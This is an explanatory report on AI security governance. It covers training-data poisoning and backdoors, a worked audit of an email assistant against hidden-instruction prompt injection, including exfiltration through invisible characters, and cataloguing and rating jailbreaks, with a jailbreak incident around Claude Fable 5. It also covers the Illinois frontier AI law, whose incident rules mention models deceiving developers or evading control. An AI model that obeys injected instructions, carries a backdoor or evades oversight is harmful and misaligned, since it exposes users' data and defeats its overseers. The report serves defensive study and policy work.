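Limiting an agent's tools doesn't reveal whether someone has poisoned the model's training data. Alhajjar and colleagues recommend that developers keep provenance records, which could show where each document came from, when the developer collected it and who could have altered it.

Reading a sample of the training data is a poor substitute for the test. Souly and colleagues' attack on the largest model they trained succeeded with 250 poisoned documents in training data equivalent to about 155 million documents of the same length. An auditor who read 10,000 of those documents at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250.

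With provenance records, a developer who learns that a website was compromised in March can find every document collected from it since then, and every model trained on those documents. The records can't show that a document is harmless, because an attacker may have edited a reputable source without anyone noticing. They also don't protect a customer from a dishonest developer. To address this, Brundage and colleagues' AAL-3 includes cryptographic proof of how the developer trained the model.

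### Does the default discourage testing?

If everyone must assume that a model is vulnerable, a developer might see no point in paying for tests. The assumption also seems unfair to developers who have made their models harder to attack. In the multi-agent tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, attacks without CaMeL succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never in 949 attempts on GPT-5.5. Treating these models identically means discarding useful information.

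The objection is sound if no evidence can ever change how customers or regulators treat a model. But the default only needs to settle whether an attack could succeed. Test results can still inform decisions about how often attacks are likely to succeed. Under "plan then execute", for instance, an injection can corrupt the body of an email, but this should happen less often with a more resistant model. A customer therefore has good reason to prefer GPT-5.5 to GPT-4.1, even though neither should be allowed to send private data unsupervised. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero for GPT-5.5 may reflect the attacks in their benchmark rather than immunity to stronger ones.

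The default can encourage testing if it puts the developer at a disadvantage. Casper and colleagues mention regulatory penalty defaults, which are unfavourable rules that apply to a company until it discloses what a regulator wants to know. A regulator could require human approval for every action of an untested agent, and relax this for low-risk actions once the developer has published strong test results. This might not work if the developer prefers the restrictions to the expense of testing.

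### An audit with only API access

Suppose a company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email, searches their mailboxes and sends messages. An auditor has to report on the assistant with access only to an ordinary customer account and the API. The figures in this example are invented.

The auditor sets up a test mailbox containing a made-up secret, and an outside address to receive anything that leaks. Before attempting an attack, the auditor acts as a normal user. The assistant summarises an email from a stranger, finds the secret when asked, and sends it to the outside address without requesting approval. These actions are enough to show that the assistant has all three properties in Meta's rule.

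If the assistant had refused to send the message, the auditor would not have known whether the software forbade it or the model declined. An auditor in this position can prove that a permission exists but can't rule one out.

Next, the auditor draws 600 emails at random from a documented set of attacks, each containing hidden instructions to disclose the secret, and sends them. None succeeds. By the arithmetic for null results, up to 0.5% of such attacks could still work. An attacker who sent one to each of 10,000 customers might obtain data from up to 50 of them, and one who adapted to the assistant's responses might do better.

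| Subject | What the auditor can claim | What the auditor must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The assistant can read a stranger's email, search private mail and send to new addresses without approval | It may have other permissions that the test didn't reveal |
| Resistance to injection | None of the 600 attempts succeeded | Some other injection would succeed |
| Safeguards | The system as a whole stopped these attacks | A single filter may have done all the work |
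| Training data | Nothing | The model may contain a backdoor |
| Later versions | Nothing | An update may make attacks easier |

The company should remove the email assistant's right to send messages. The assistant would be of little use if it couldn't read strangers' messages or search the mailbox, but it could still do most of its job by saving drafts for the customer to send. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is authorised to take there. The company should therefore make the change in the assistant's credential. If it only instructed the model not to send anything, the protection would depend on the model following that instruction.

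Fixing the recipient in advance would allow automatic sending, but it would not protect every message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a user who asks the assistant to reply to an email with the information the sender wants. If the sender is the attacker, the reply could send private data to the attacker even though the recipient was approved. A hidden instruction could make the assistant search for more data and encode it in invisible characters. The company should strip such characters from drafts, and the customer still has to read each draft before sending it.

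It would be wrong for the auditor to report that the assistant is secure against prompt injection. Reporting only that the tests found no vulnerability would be accurate but misleading. A better finding would read:

Between 2 and 6 November 2026, we used a customer account to send the assistant 600 emails containing hidden instructions to disclose a test secret. None succeeded. At 95% confidence, up to 0.5% of attacks from the same set could still work. We did not test attacks that adapt to the assistant's responses, and we could not examine the model's weights or training data, or switch off its filters. We therefore assume a malicious email can take control of the assistant. Because the assistant can search private mail and send messages without approval, such an email could disclose anything in the mailbox. The company should remove the assistant's permission to send messages and have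 it save drafts instead. Our test result no longer holds if the company changes the model, the filters or the assistant's tools. Our recommendation applies as long as the assistant reads both private mail and mail from strangers.

If the company agrees, the auditor can check the change without further access, as long as the mail service shows customers what permissions a connected app has and lists sending as a separate permission. The auditor needs to repeat this check when the app's permissions change, but not every time the company updates the model.

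## How AI weaknesses are catalogued and rated

Only one company learns of the auditor's finding about the email assistant. Other companies sell assistants with the same weakness, but their customers can look it up only if someone has recorded it publicly. Such records have existed for software flaws since 1999. Specialists disagree about whether they should cover AI models, because the records work best for flaws that a developer can fix one at a time.

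### CWE, CVE and CVSS

Security teams rely on four linked standards:

- The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) names kinds of weakness, such as SQL injection.
- Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) gives a number to each individual flaw in a particular product.
- The Common Platform Enumeration (CPE) gives products standard names, so that an organisation can check whether it uses an affected one.
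- The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10.

Suppose a researcher finds that version 4.1 of a web shop program lets visitors inject SQL through the surname field. She tells the vendor privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before she publishes, a practice known as coordinated vulnerability disclosure. MITRE, the US nonprofit that runs the CVE system, or an organisation it has authorised, then assigns the flaw a number. The public entry names the kind of weakness, lists version 4.1 as affected and gives a severity score. A shop owner who reads it knows what to upgrade and how urgently, and can forget about the flaw once the fixed version, 4.2, is running.

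*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) explains why models fit this routine badly. Most customers reach a model through an API that hides its version, and once the developer has changed the model, nobody can reproduce the problem. The line between broken and repaired is also unclear, since an update might cut a jailbreak's success rate from 60% to 5% without stopping it. People also expect a model to make some mistakes. Telling a spam filter's developer that it missed one email is of little use, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for routine retraining, but a simple method for getting emails past the filter is worth reporting.

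By one 2024 count, MITRE recognised only two CVE entries involving machine learning. One concerned an email security product from Proofpoint. An outsider who collected enough of its model's scores for messages could train a copy of the model and use the copy to find weaknesses. The remedy was to make the product reveal less information. When researchers found a way past Cylance's malware detector, CERT, which coordinates vulnerability reports, issued a public notice, but the flaw received no CVE number.

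### NVIDIA's case against numbering models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends the practice of rarely assigning CVE numbers to models. Before assigning one, NVIDIA would ask whether the model has failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that a number would help users find and repair it. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both questions is almost always no. Any model that attackers can access without restriction is open to the known families of attack, so an entry for one model would only restate a property of all of them.

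NVIDIA goes through the attacks in turn and places the fault elsewhere in every case but the last:

| Problem | Where NVIDIA places the fault | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Someone copies the model by querying it | The application's access controls and overly detailed outputs | Control access and reveal less |
| The model leaks its training data | The system around the model | Monitor queries, or use training methods that protect privacy |
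| Jailbreaks and other hostile inputs | The application, which fails to detect or limit them | Filter and restrict in the application |
| Malicious code runs when a program loads a model file | The framework or the file format | Use a safe format or another framework |
| Someone plants a backdoor through training data | The weights themselves | Possibly a CVE number, though checks on origin may work better |

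The exception makes sense because a poisoned weights file is a specific object. Someone who had downloaded it could look up its number and delete it, much as the shop owner replaces version 4.1.

NVIDIA publishes AI models as well as selling the chips they run on, so it benefits if nobody can publicly register a defect against a model's weights. But it also makes frameworks, and its rule would assign entries to those, so self-interest doesn't fully explain its argument. The Proofpoint case also supports NVIDIA's argument, since the weakness came from a model but the fix was in the product around it.

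The argument is weaker for prompt injection. NVIDIA compares a model under attack to a database under SQL injection, where the database works as designed and the application is at fault for passing on a hostile query. But a programmer can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, and language models have no equivalent, as David C pointed out. It seems odd to put all the blame on the application's programmer, the one party that can't remove the weakness.

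Attributing the fault to frameworks also works only if their maintainers agree, and the organisations that received Shaikh and Montaruli's reports of tool poisoning did not.

In its second question, NVIDIA also wrongly assumes that users can learn nothing about any one model from a weakness common to all models. FAR.AI's prices for the four models in its test ranged from $58 to more than $14,200, so users could learn a great deal about a particular model. A CVE number would be a poor way to convey this because it only marks a version as affected or unaffected, and all four models share the weakness. A customer choosing between them needs the success rates or the costs.

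### RAND's case for cataloguing the classes

The RAND study by Alhajjar and colleagues, published on 30 July 2026, starts from much the same facts but makes a different recommendation. It finds that many of its 31 classes of weakness can be only partly patched, and it calls for adding AI-specific weaknesses to the global standards for managing vulnerabilities, with clear criteria for classifying them.

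One method catalogues the weaknesses of a generative AI system by component, from the training data and the conversion of text into tokens, through the layers of the network, to the interfaces that users see. For each component, it identifies which weaknesses arise there and why. A list of attacks, such as the MLCommons taxonomy, instead sorts prompts by the trick they use. Many tricks may exploit the same weakness, and new tricks appear faster than new components.

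Data poisoning and prompt injection show what the method adds. Poisoning enters through the training data and ends up in the weights, so updating the surrounding software can't remove it. The controls therefore belong at the point of entry, in dataset governance and provenance records. Prompt injection enters through the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time. Attackers can inject prompts through retrieval systems, which fetch documents and add them to that text, so the controls include restrictions on what those systems retrieve. Alhajjar and colleagues find the most threatening weaknesses concentrated in the training data, the context window and retrieval.

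This way of sorting shows a gap in NVIDIA's proposal. A company that builds an email assistant on somebody else's model can restrict the mail it retrieves, but it can't inspect or clean the model's training data. If the application's developer is responsible for mitigation, the company can't do the part that RAND puts first.

Otherwise the two positions are closer than they look. NVIDIA objects to giving a general weakness a separate CVE number for every model. A catalogue of classes would record the weakness once, as CWE does for SQL injection, without attributing it to a particular product. CVE numbers could then go to poisoned weights files and to faulty applications and frameworks, where users can do something about the problem. The two positions still differ on whether to call the general weakness a vulnerability. NVIDIA says that CVE's definition excludes it, because the model is doing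 what its training made it do.

A catalogue entry for a class of weakness would stay open for a long time. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that manipulating models into bypassing their constraints has kept first place through two editions of a ranking based on the views of hundreds of security professionals, despite heavy spending on defences. Designers can use such an entry to decide what to plan for, but customers need a test to find out whether this month's version of a model is better than last month's.

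### Reporting a flaw that isn't a vulnerability

Cattell and colleagues would change what people can report. CVE covers weaknesses that harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a component, which leaves out a model that treats one group of people unfairly. They propose the wider term "flaw", meaning any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope that the developer has defined for the model. Their process, coordinated flaw disclosure, has four parts:

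- an extended model card, a public document in which the developer states what the model is for, what it should not do and where its limits lie;
- a way to widen that scope when many people use the model for something the developer didn't foresee;
- an independent panel to settle disputes;
- automated verification, which reruns a reported problem to see whether it recurs.

Suppose the card for an email assistant states that it treats messages only as material to summarise, never as instructions. A researcher who finds that it follows hidden instructions can cite the card without having to show that any secret leaked. The automated check repeats the attack enough times to distinguish a pattern from a stray error. If the company replies that the failure rate is normal for such a product, the panel settles the dispute.

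The panel matters because outsiders can't easily tell when either side is wrong. Someone may submit examples that look damning but reflect only the errors expected of any model, or a company may dismiss a real defect on statistical grounds that nobody else can check. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a company that claims, with an auditor's confirmation, that its model is free of demographic bias. If a researcher later finds bias against a group the auditor never examined, that group needs to know, and the company deserves a chance to respond. But the researcher's sample may itself be biased.

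The definition of a flaw has a loophole for structural vulnerabilities. A flaw must be unexpected and out of scope, and the scope includes the model's known limitations. A developer could therefore write "may follow instructions hidden in emails" on the model card, and prompt injection would no longer count as a flaw, though customers would be warned of it. Widening the scope could close part of the loophole, since email assistants normally read mail from strangers.

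None of this tells a developer or a government how serious a particular jailbreak is. In June 2026 that question became urgent.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block dangerous cyber requests, and limited Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners.

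Two days later, Amazon called US officials to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted the administration. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including its own foreign staff. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users that night. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

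The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written the same day, gives a jailbreak as the company's "understanding" of the reason. Its later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), says the order came after the government learned of Amazon's report. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that nothing would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the think tank CNAS, gives a similar account. The link between the jailbreak and the order is therefore well supported, but the evidence comes from Anthropic and unnamed officials.

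The parties disagreed about how bad the jailbreak was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic tested other models and found that weaker ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and had received the report from Anthropic, told Axios that the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

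An administration official told Axios that other models are not national security threats because they don't reach the bar Mythos set. This suggests that the two sides were rating different things. Anthropic rated what the bypass had produced, while the official's remark concerns what the model could do for someone who bypassed all its safeguards. One narrow bypass is weak evidence that a complete one is achievable, and thousands of hours of testing before release had found no universal jailbreak. But Anthropic expected someone to find one eventually. AI Frontiers adds that even limited jailbreaks are dangerous when they target high-risk domains.

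Anthropic responded with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases and also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. The filter is outside the model's weights, where NVIDIA thinks repairs belong. As with any repair of a single instance, the 99% figure is little evidence of how well the filter blocks other techniques.

When Anthropic announced the model's return, it said that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first, and governments had none for deciding when to act. It began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Fortune (2026) reports that the plan also included a shared playbook for responding.

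### The Jailbreak Rating Framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework covers jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum will take comments until 21 December. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum advises against relying on the framework before then.

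The framework gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure its severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure how likely attackers are to use it.

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing tools and models offer | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
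| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to keep steering the model | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain also sets the minimum and maximum rating. A hypothetical case shows why adding the scores would not be enough. A specialist spends heavily on computing to find a jailbreak that restores a model's full ability to discover vulnerabilities and write malware. At first only an expert can use it, but a year later someone publishes a tool that lets a novice use it too. Later, a free model can do the same work without a jailbreak.

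| Score (invented case) | When found | When the tool appears | When a free model can do the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Sum | 6 | 12 | 9 |

If the scores were simply added, the jailbreak would rate higher at the end, when it gives attackers no abilities they don't already have, than at the start, when it unlocked abilities they could get nowhere else. The ceiling limits the last rating, and the floor keeps the first from falling too far just because the technique is hard to find and use. Tom's Hardware does not give the exact limits or the cut-offs between ratings, so the sums can't be converted into final ratings.

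A developer still can't ignore a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain, but the Forum would leave it to ordinary policies and security ratings.

Tom's Hardware finds the framework strikingly similar to a draft that Anthropic published in July, which has nearly the same four scores. In the draft, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring. The baseline for measuring that gain moves as other tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbreak that led a model to find it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

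Unlike the Forum's ceiling, Anthropic's draft lets assessors adjust the total only upward. They may raise the level if, for example, a jailbreak exploits a fundamental capability that will take a long time to patch. A structural vulnerability could count against a model this way, whereas the four scores describe only the technique and what it unlocks.

A baseline that moves with the alternatives available to attackers helps a developer decide what to fix first, but it is a poor measure of overall danger. Those alternatives include other language models with weaker safeguards. If one company released a powerful model that was easy to break, jailbreaks of similar models from more careful companies would score lower, even though attackers as a group would be better off.

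An earlier score from 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI models, leaves capability gain out. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.3 × *T* + 0.3 × *F*)

Here *V* is the share of vendors affected, *M* the share of models affected, *T* the share of test subjects the jailbreak can be adapted to, and *F* the average fidelity of the outputs. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, adapts to 2 of 3 subjects and has 80% fidelity scores 6.95. This score comes closer to measuring whether a weakness is structural, because a jailbreak that works across vendors is unlikely to depend on one company's mistake. But a technique that got every model to repeat freely available information could score near 10.

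Neither kind of score suits prompt injection. A hidden instruction that makes an email assistant leak its owner's files does not make the attacker better at hacking, so its capability gain would be close to zero. The damage depends on what the assistant can access, which is a property of the application, and CVE and CVSS already cover applications.

On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would have scored zero for capability gain and so received the lowest level on the company's draft scale. But the draft also lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable 5's filters should block, and in one case the bypass had produced an exploit demonstration. Rating the bypass by the type of task would therefore have made it seem more serious than rating it by what attackers gained.

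A shared scale would have shown officials that they needed to ask whether other available models could do the same work, but it would not have settled who should make the comparison. Anthropic tested the rival models itself while its product was offline, then published a scale on which its own result counts as harmless. The government would have found a rating of zero easier to accept from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the repair.

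## Which questions governance frameworks can answer

A severity score describes a jailbreak that somebody has already found. A governance framework is a law, standard or company policy for managing the risks of AI, and it should set out which attacks a developer must test for and what happens when a model fails. Many frameworks are so general that it is hard to tell whether following one would make any difference to a model with a known weakness.

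One way to find out what a governance framework can answer is to ask a concrete question about a particular model and attack class, such as "Did anyone test this email assistant for prompt injection, and what did they find?", then look for the answer in the framework's text. General language is much less likely to answer that question than a broad one like "Does the framework cover security?", because almost every framework covers security somehow.

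### Seven questions

Seven questions cover most of what a buyer, auditor or regulator needs to know:

1. Which attack classes must the developer consider? A developer that can choose freely might test thoroughly for jailbreaks and never look for data poisoning.
2. Has anyone tested this model for this class? The answer has to concern the version on sale, because an update can change the results.
3. What access did the testers have, and how hard did they try? Differences in access and effort explain much of why UK AISI broke GPT-5.6 and FAR.AI did not.
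4. What counts as failing? If nobody sets a threshold beforehand, a developer can look at the results first and then call them acceptable.
5. What should people assume if nobody ran a test? Without a default, an untested model may look no worse than one that passed.
6. What follows from failure? It could be a delayed release, a limit on what the model can reach, a fine, or only bad publicity.
7. When must someone repeat the test? A result with no expiry date will eventually describe a model that nobody uses any more.

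A law can't contain test results for a model that doesn't exist yet. But if it requires someone to publish a record of testing, readers can look up whether anyone has tested a given model.

A framework answers a question if two people who read it separately would give the same answer. A rule requiring "appropriate" testing doesn't do this, because readers may disagree about what is appropriate. Some frameworks instead name a party who must decide, such as the developer or a standards body. This is more useful than not addressing the question, because readers know where to look next, but they still have to find the answer in another document.

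### The Illinois law

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first law to make the largest AI developers pay for a yearly independent audit. California and New York have frontier AI laws but require nothing similar.

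The Act covers models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers of these models whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. From 1 January 2028, these large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the security of unreleased weights, but the developer decides what to write about each one.

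Twelve companies had voluntarily published such a document by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Illinois will make these promises legally binding for the largest developers.

None of the ten subjects is an attack class, because the Act starts from harms. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of these things:

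- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition excludes some of the misuse that jailbreak tests cover. Help with a conventional bomb isn't on the list. Help with writing malware probably isn't either if a person directs the work, because a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful oversight. FAR.AI tested for both kinds of help. The damage from an email assistant leaking one customer's files would be far below the threshold.

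### What Illinois developers must publish

A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer's report must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. A buyer should therefore be able to learn whether anyone assessed the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

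However, the buyer may not learn much about the test. The Act doesn't require the developer to disclose results for each attack class, the number of attacks, or what access the testers had. A developer could perhaps comply by writing that outside experts had tested its safeguards and found them adequate. The Act prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses statements they made reasonably and in good faith.

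Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of these incidents involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. A tester's discovery of a universal jailbreak does not count as an incident. Even if the Act had been in force when UK AISI repeatedly broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards, OpenAI would not have had to report the findings as incidents.

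### What the auditors will check

The yearly audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted copies of everything it publishes under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

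Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes this as an audit of compliance with the Act's framework requirements. The auditor has to state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. For example, if a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will attack every new model for a month before release, the auditor can check the contracts, dates and results. The auditor doesn't have to attack the model or decide whether a month was long enough.

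Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins put the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

An earlier version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill penalized companies for failing to publish a required document, making misleading statements, skipping the audit, not reporting an incident, or breaking their own framework, but not for a model's failure under attack.

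### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with its leaderboard in July 2026, takes nearly the opposite approach. It specifies the attacks a model should withstand and lets the developer choose the defenses. Timm and colleagues write that safeguards should ensure that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks can reliably elicit operational compliance" in the five domains they tested. "These jailbreaks" are the 67 techniques in their toolkit and the combinations a tester can build from them.

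The toolkit contains techniques rather than a fixed set of prompts. Timm and colleagues expected prompts copied word for word from the internet to work poorly, because developers patch the ones that circulate widely. So they kept the idea behind each prompt and wrote a new version that would work with any harmful request.

The technical report shows whether a particular model has been through the test. It lists seven models from four developers, the weeks of testing, and the reasoning level for each model, meaning how much it deliberates before answering. More deliberation generally makes a model harder to jailbreak, so FAR.AI mostly used high settings. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well in pilot tests, were first screened at a medium setting. FAR.AI would have retried any attack that passed this screen at a high setting. The two models' clean results are therefore slightly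 more impressive than if FAR.AI had used the high setting throughout.

Timm and colleagues define a universal jailbreak in two slightly different ways, once as an attack that succeeds on more than 75% of requests in a domain and once as an attack that succeeds on at least 75%. Each domain has 72 requests, so an attack that succeeded on 54 of them, exactly 75%, would count under the second definition but not the first. This makes no practical difference for a model with hundreds of universal jailbreaks, but it could decide whether a model passes if the most successful attack against it scored exactly 54.

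"Readily discoverable" is also vague. FAR.AI tried 1,500 attacks out of more than 100 million possible combinations. If another team tried 100,000 and found one universal jailbreak, it would be hard to say whether the model had failed the standard or the team had just searched harder than "readily" implies.

The standard covers only jailbreaks, one of the four main attack classes. The testers sent messages directly to each model in a chat, without connecting it to tools, so they did not test whether a malicious web page could hijack an agent. Version 1.0 also excludes poisoned training data, changes to the weights, and jailbreaks that adapt to the target.

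### How the two compare

The table puts the seven questions to both texts, with dates as they stand in December 2026.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Which attack classes must the developer consider? | The framework rules name none | 67 jailbreak techniques and their combinations |
| Has anyone tested this model for this class? | Large developers must summarise their risk assessments, but not by attack class | The leaderboard gives a result for each model tested |
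| What access did the testers have, and how hard did they try? | The report must give "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved"; no minimum | Ordinary API access; 1,000 random and 500 expert-guided attacks |
| What counts as failing? | The framework must describe "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" | One universal jailbreak, which works on about three quarters of 72 requests in a domain |
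| What should people assume if nobody ran a test? | No rule | No rule |
| What follows from failure? | Fines for breaking the Act; no set consequence for a model that fails a test | A poor public result; no penalty |
| When must someone repeat the test? | New assessments for new or "substantially modified" models; the developer explains what "substantially" means | FAR.AI plans to test each major new model |
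| When does it apply? | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Available since 29 July 2026; voluntary |

Neither text sets a default rule for untested models. A developer that never tests an agent for prompt injection doesn't break the Minimal Standard, which doesn't cover prompt injection, and would break the Illinois Act only if it had committed to the test in its own framework. A one-sentence rule could fill this gap, such as the one suggested earlier that a person must approve an untested agent's actions. An Illinois developer could add such a rule to its framework, and the auditor would then have to check that the developer followed it.

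The Act also regulates audits more closely than the tests they review. It sets detailed rules for the auditor's independence, access and methods, but lets the developer decide what a test must involve. FAR.AI describes its tests in detail, but nobody is legally required to run or pass them.

### NIST's vocabulary and voluntary guidance

NIST published its *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is revising it. The framework is voluntary and is meant to help organisations build trustworthiness into how they design, develop, use and evaluate AI systems.

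NIST also publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems and the defences against them, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It covers attacks including data poisoning, privacy breaches, abuse, and evasion, which means altering an input so that the model makes a mistake. It aims to give people who write standards and practice guides a common language. The taxonomy helps identify which attack classes exist, but somebody else has to decide which of them a developer must consider.

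The Illinois Act could link the two. Every large developer's framework has to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A developer could adopt NIST's taxonomy in its framework and report its test results under each heading. The Act doesn't require this, but if several developers did it, buyers could compare their reports much more easily.

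NIST is working on more specific guidance. *AI Risk Meets Cyber Governance* (Betancourt, 2026) describes a preliminary draft from December 2025 that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI and offers "recommended considerations" rather than requirements. According to Betancourt, customers, investors and regulators tend to regard organisations that follow NIST's cybersecurity guidance as more secure. Voluntary guidance can therefore have commercial consequences, but this reputation is weak evidence about how secure any particular model is.

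### A compliant developer with a weak model

These differences are central to a dispute about what governance frameworks should require. Process-based frameworks specify how developers should manage risk, while outcome-based frameworks set a minimum standard that the finished model must meet.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as a step forward for the process approach. Earlier rules had companies document how they manage risk, whereas the audits will require them to show that their processes work as intended. This is an improvement, because a company can no longer publish a framework and then ignore it. But a company whose processes work as intended can still release a model that is easy to break.

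A hypothetical large developer in 2028 has a model as vulnerable to attack as Grok 4.5 was in FAR.AI's test. Under its framework, outside experts test the safeguards before each release and a senior committee reviews the results. The experts find hundreds of universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons. The committee decides that the benefits of release outweigh the risk and records its reasons. The developer then releases the model and publishes an accurate summary of the results.

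This developer has probably complied with the Act, which requires a framework that covers how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides whether to deploy. The committee did review their adequacy, and no clause on frameworks requires the safeguards to be adequate. The auditor could confirm that everyone followed the procedure, and the Attorney General would have little to object to.

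The developer would be in more legal trouble if its framework had promised to delay any model with a known universal jailbreak, because releasing the model would then break the framework and therefore the law. So the Act exposes companies with strict promises to more legal risk than companies with vague ones, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Publication creates pressure in the other direction, because customers, journalists and politicians could read that the experts had broken the safeguards hundreds of times. The strength of that pressure would depend on how much the developer included in its summary and how much it could justify redacting.

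Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* makes the general case for minimum outcomes. It argues that no current law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to deal adequately with the risks of frontier AI, and that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around some of its safety commitments in the past two years. The organisation campaigns for stronger regulation, and people can disagree about what is adequate, but the paper's claim about legal requirements fits the Illinois Act.

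It also argues that the US government in effect began licensing frontier models in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. The government had no published standard for these decisions, so few of the seven questions would have had public answers. Without a published standard, a developer can't know in advance which attacks matter or what would count as a fix. A published minimum would at least give developers and officials the same test to argue about.

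Choosing the minimum is difficult. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, observes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare between models, or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable. A legislature that wrote FAR.AI's 75% threshold into law today would adopt a number that one organisation chose for its own test. A model would pass even if an attack worked on 60% of requests for help with a nerve agent, which few people would consider safe.

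### Do lists of attacks go out of date?

Defenders of the process approach can argue that any fixed list of attacks will soon be incomplete. FAR.AI's list was incomplete when it appeared, since it left out adaptive methods such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which would have cost too much to run against every model. A rule requiring developers to look for the strongest attacks currently known would have covered those methods.

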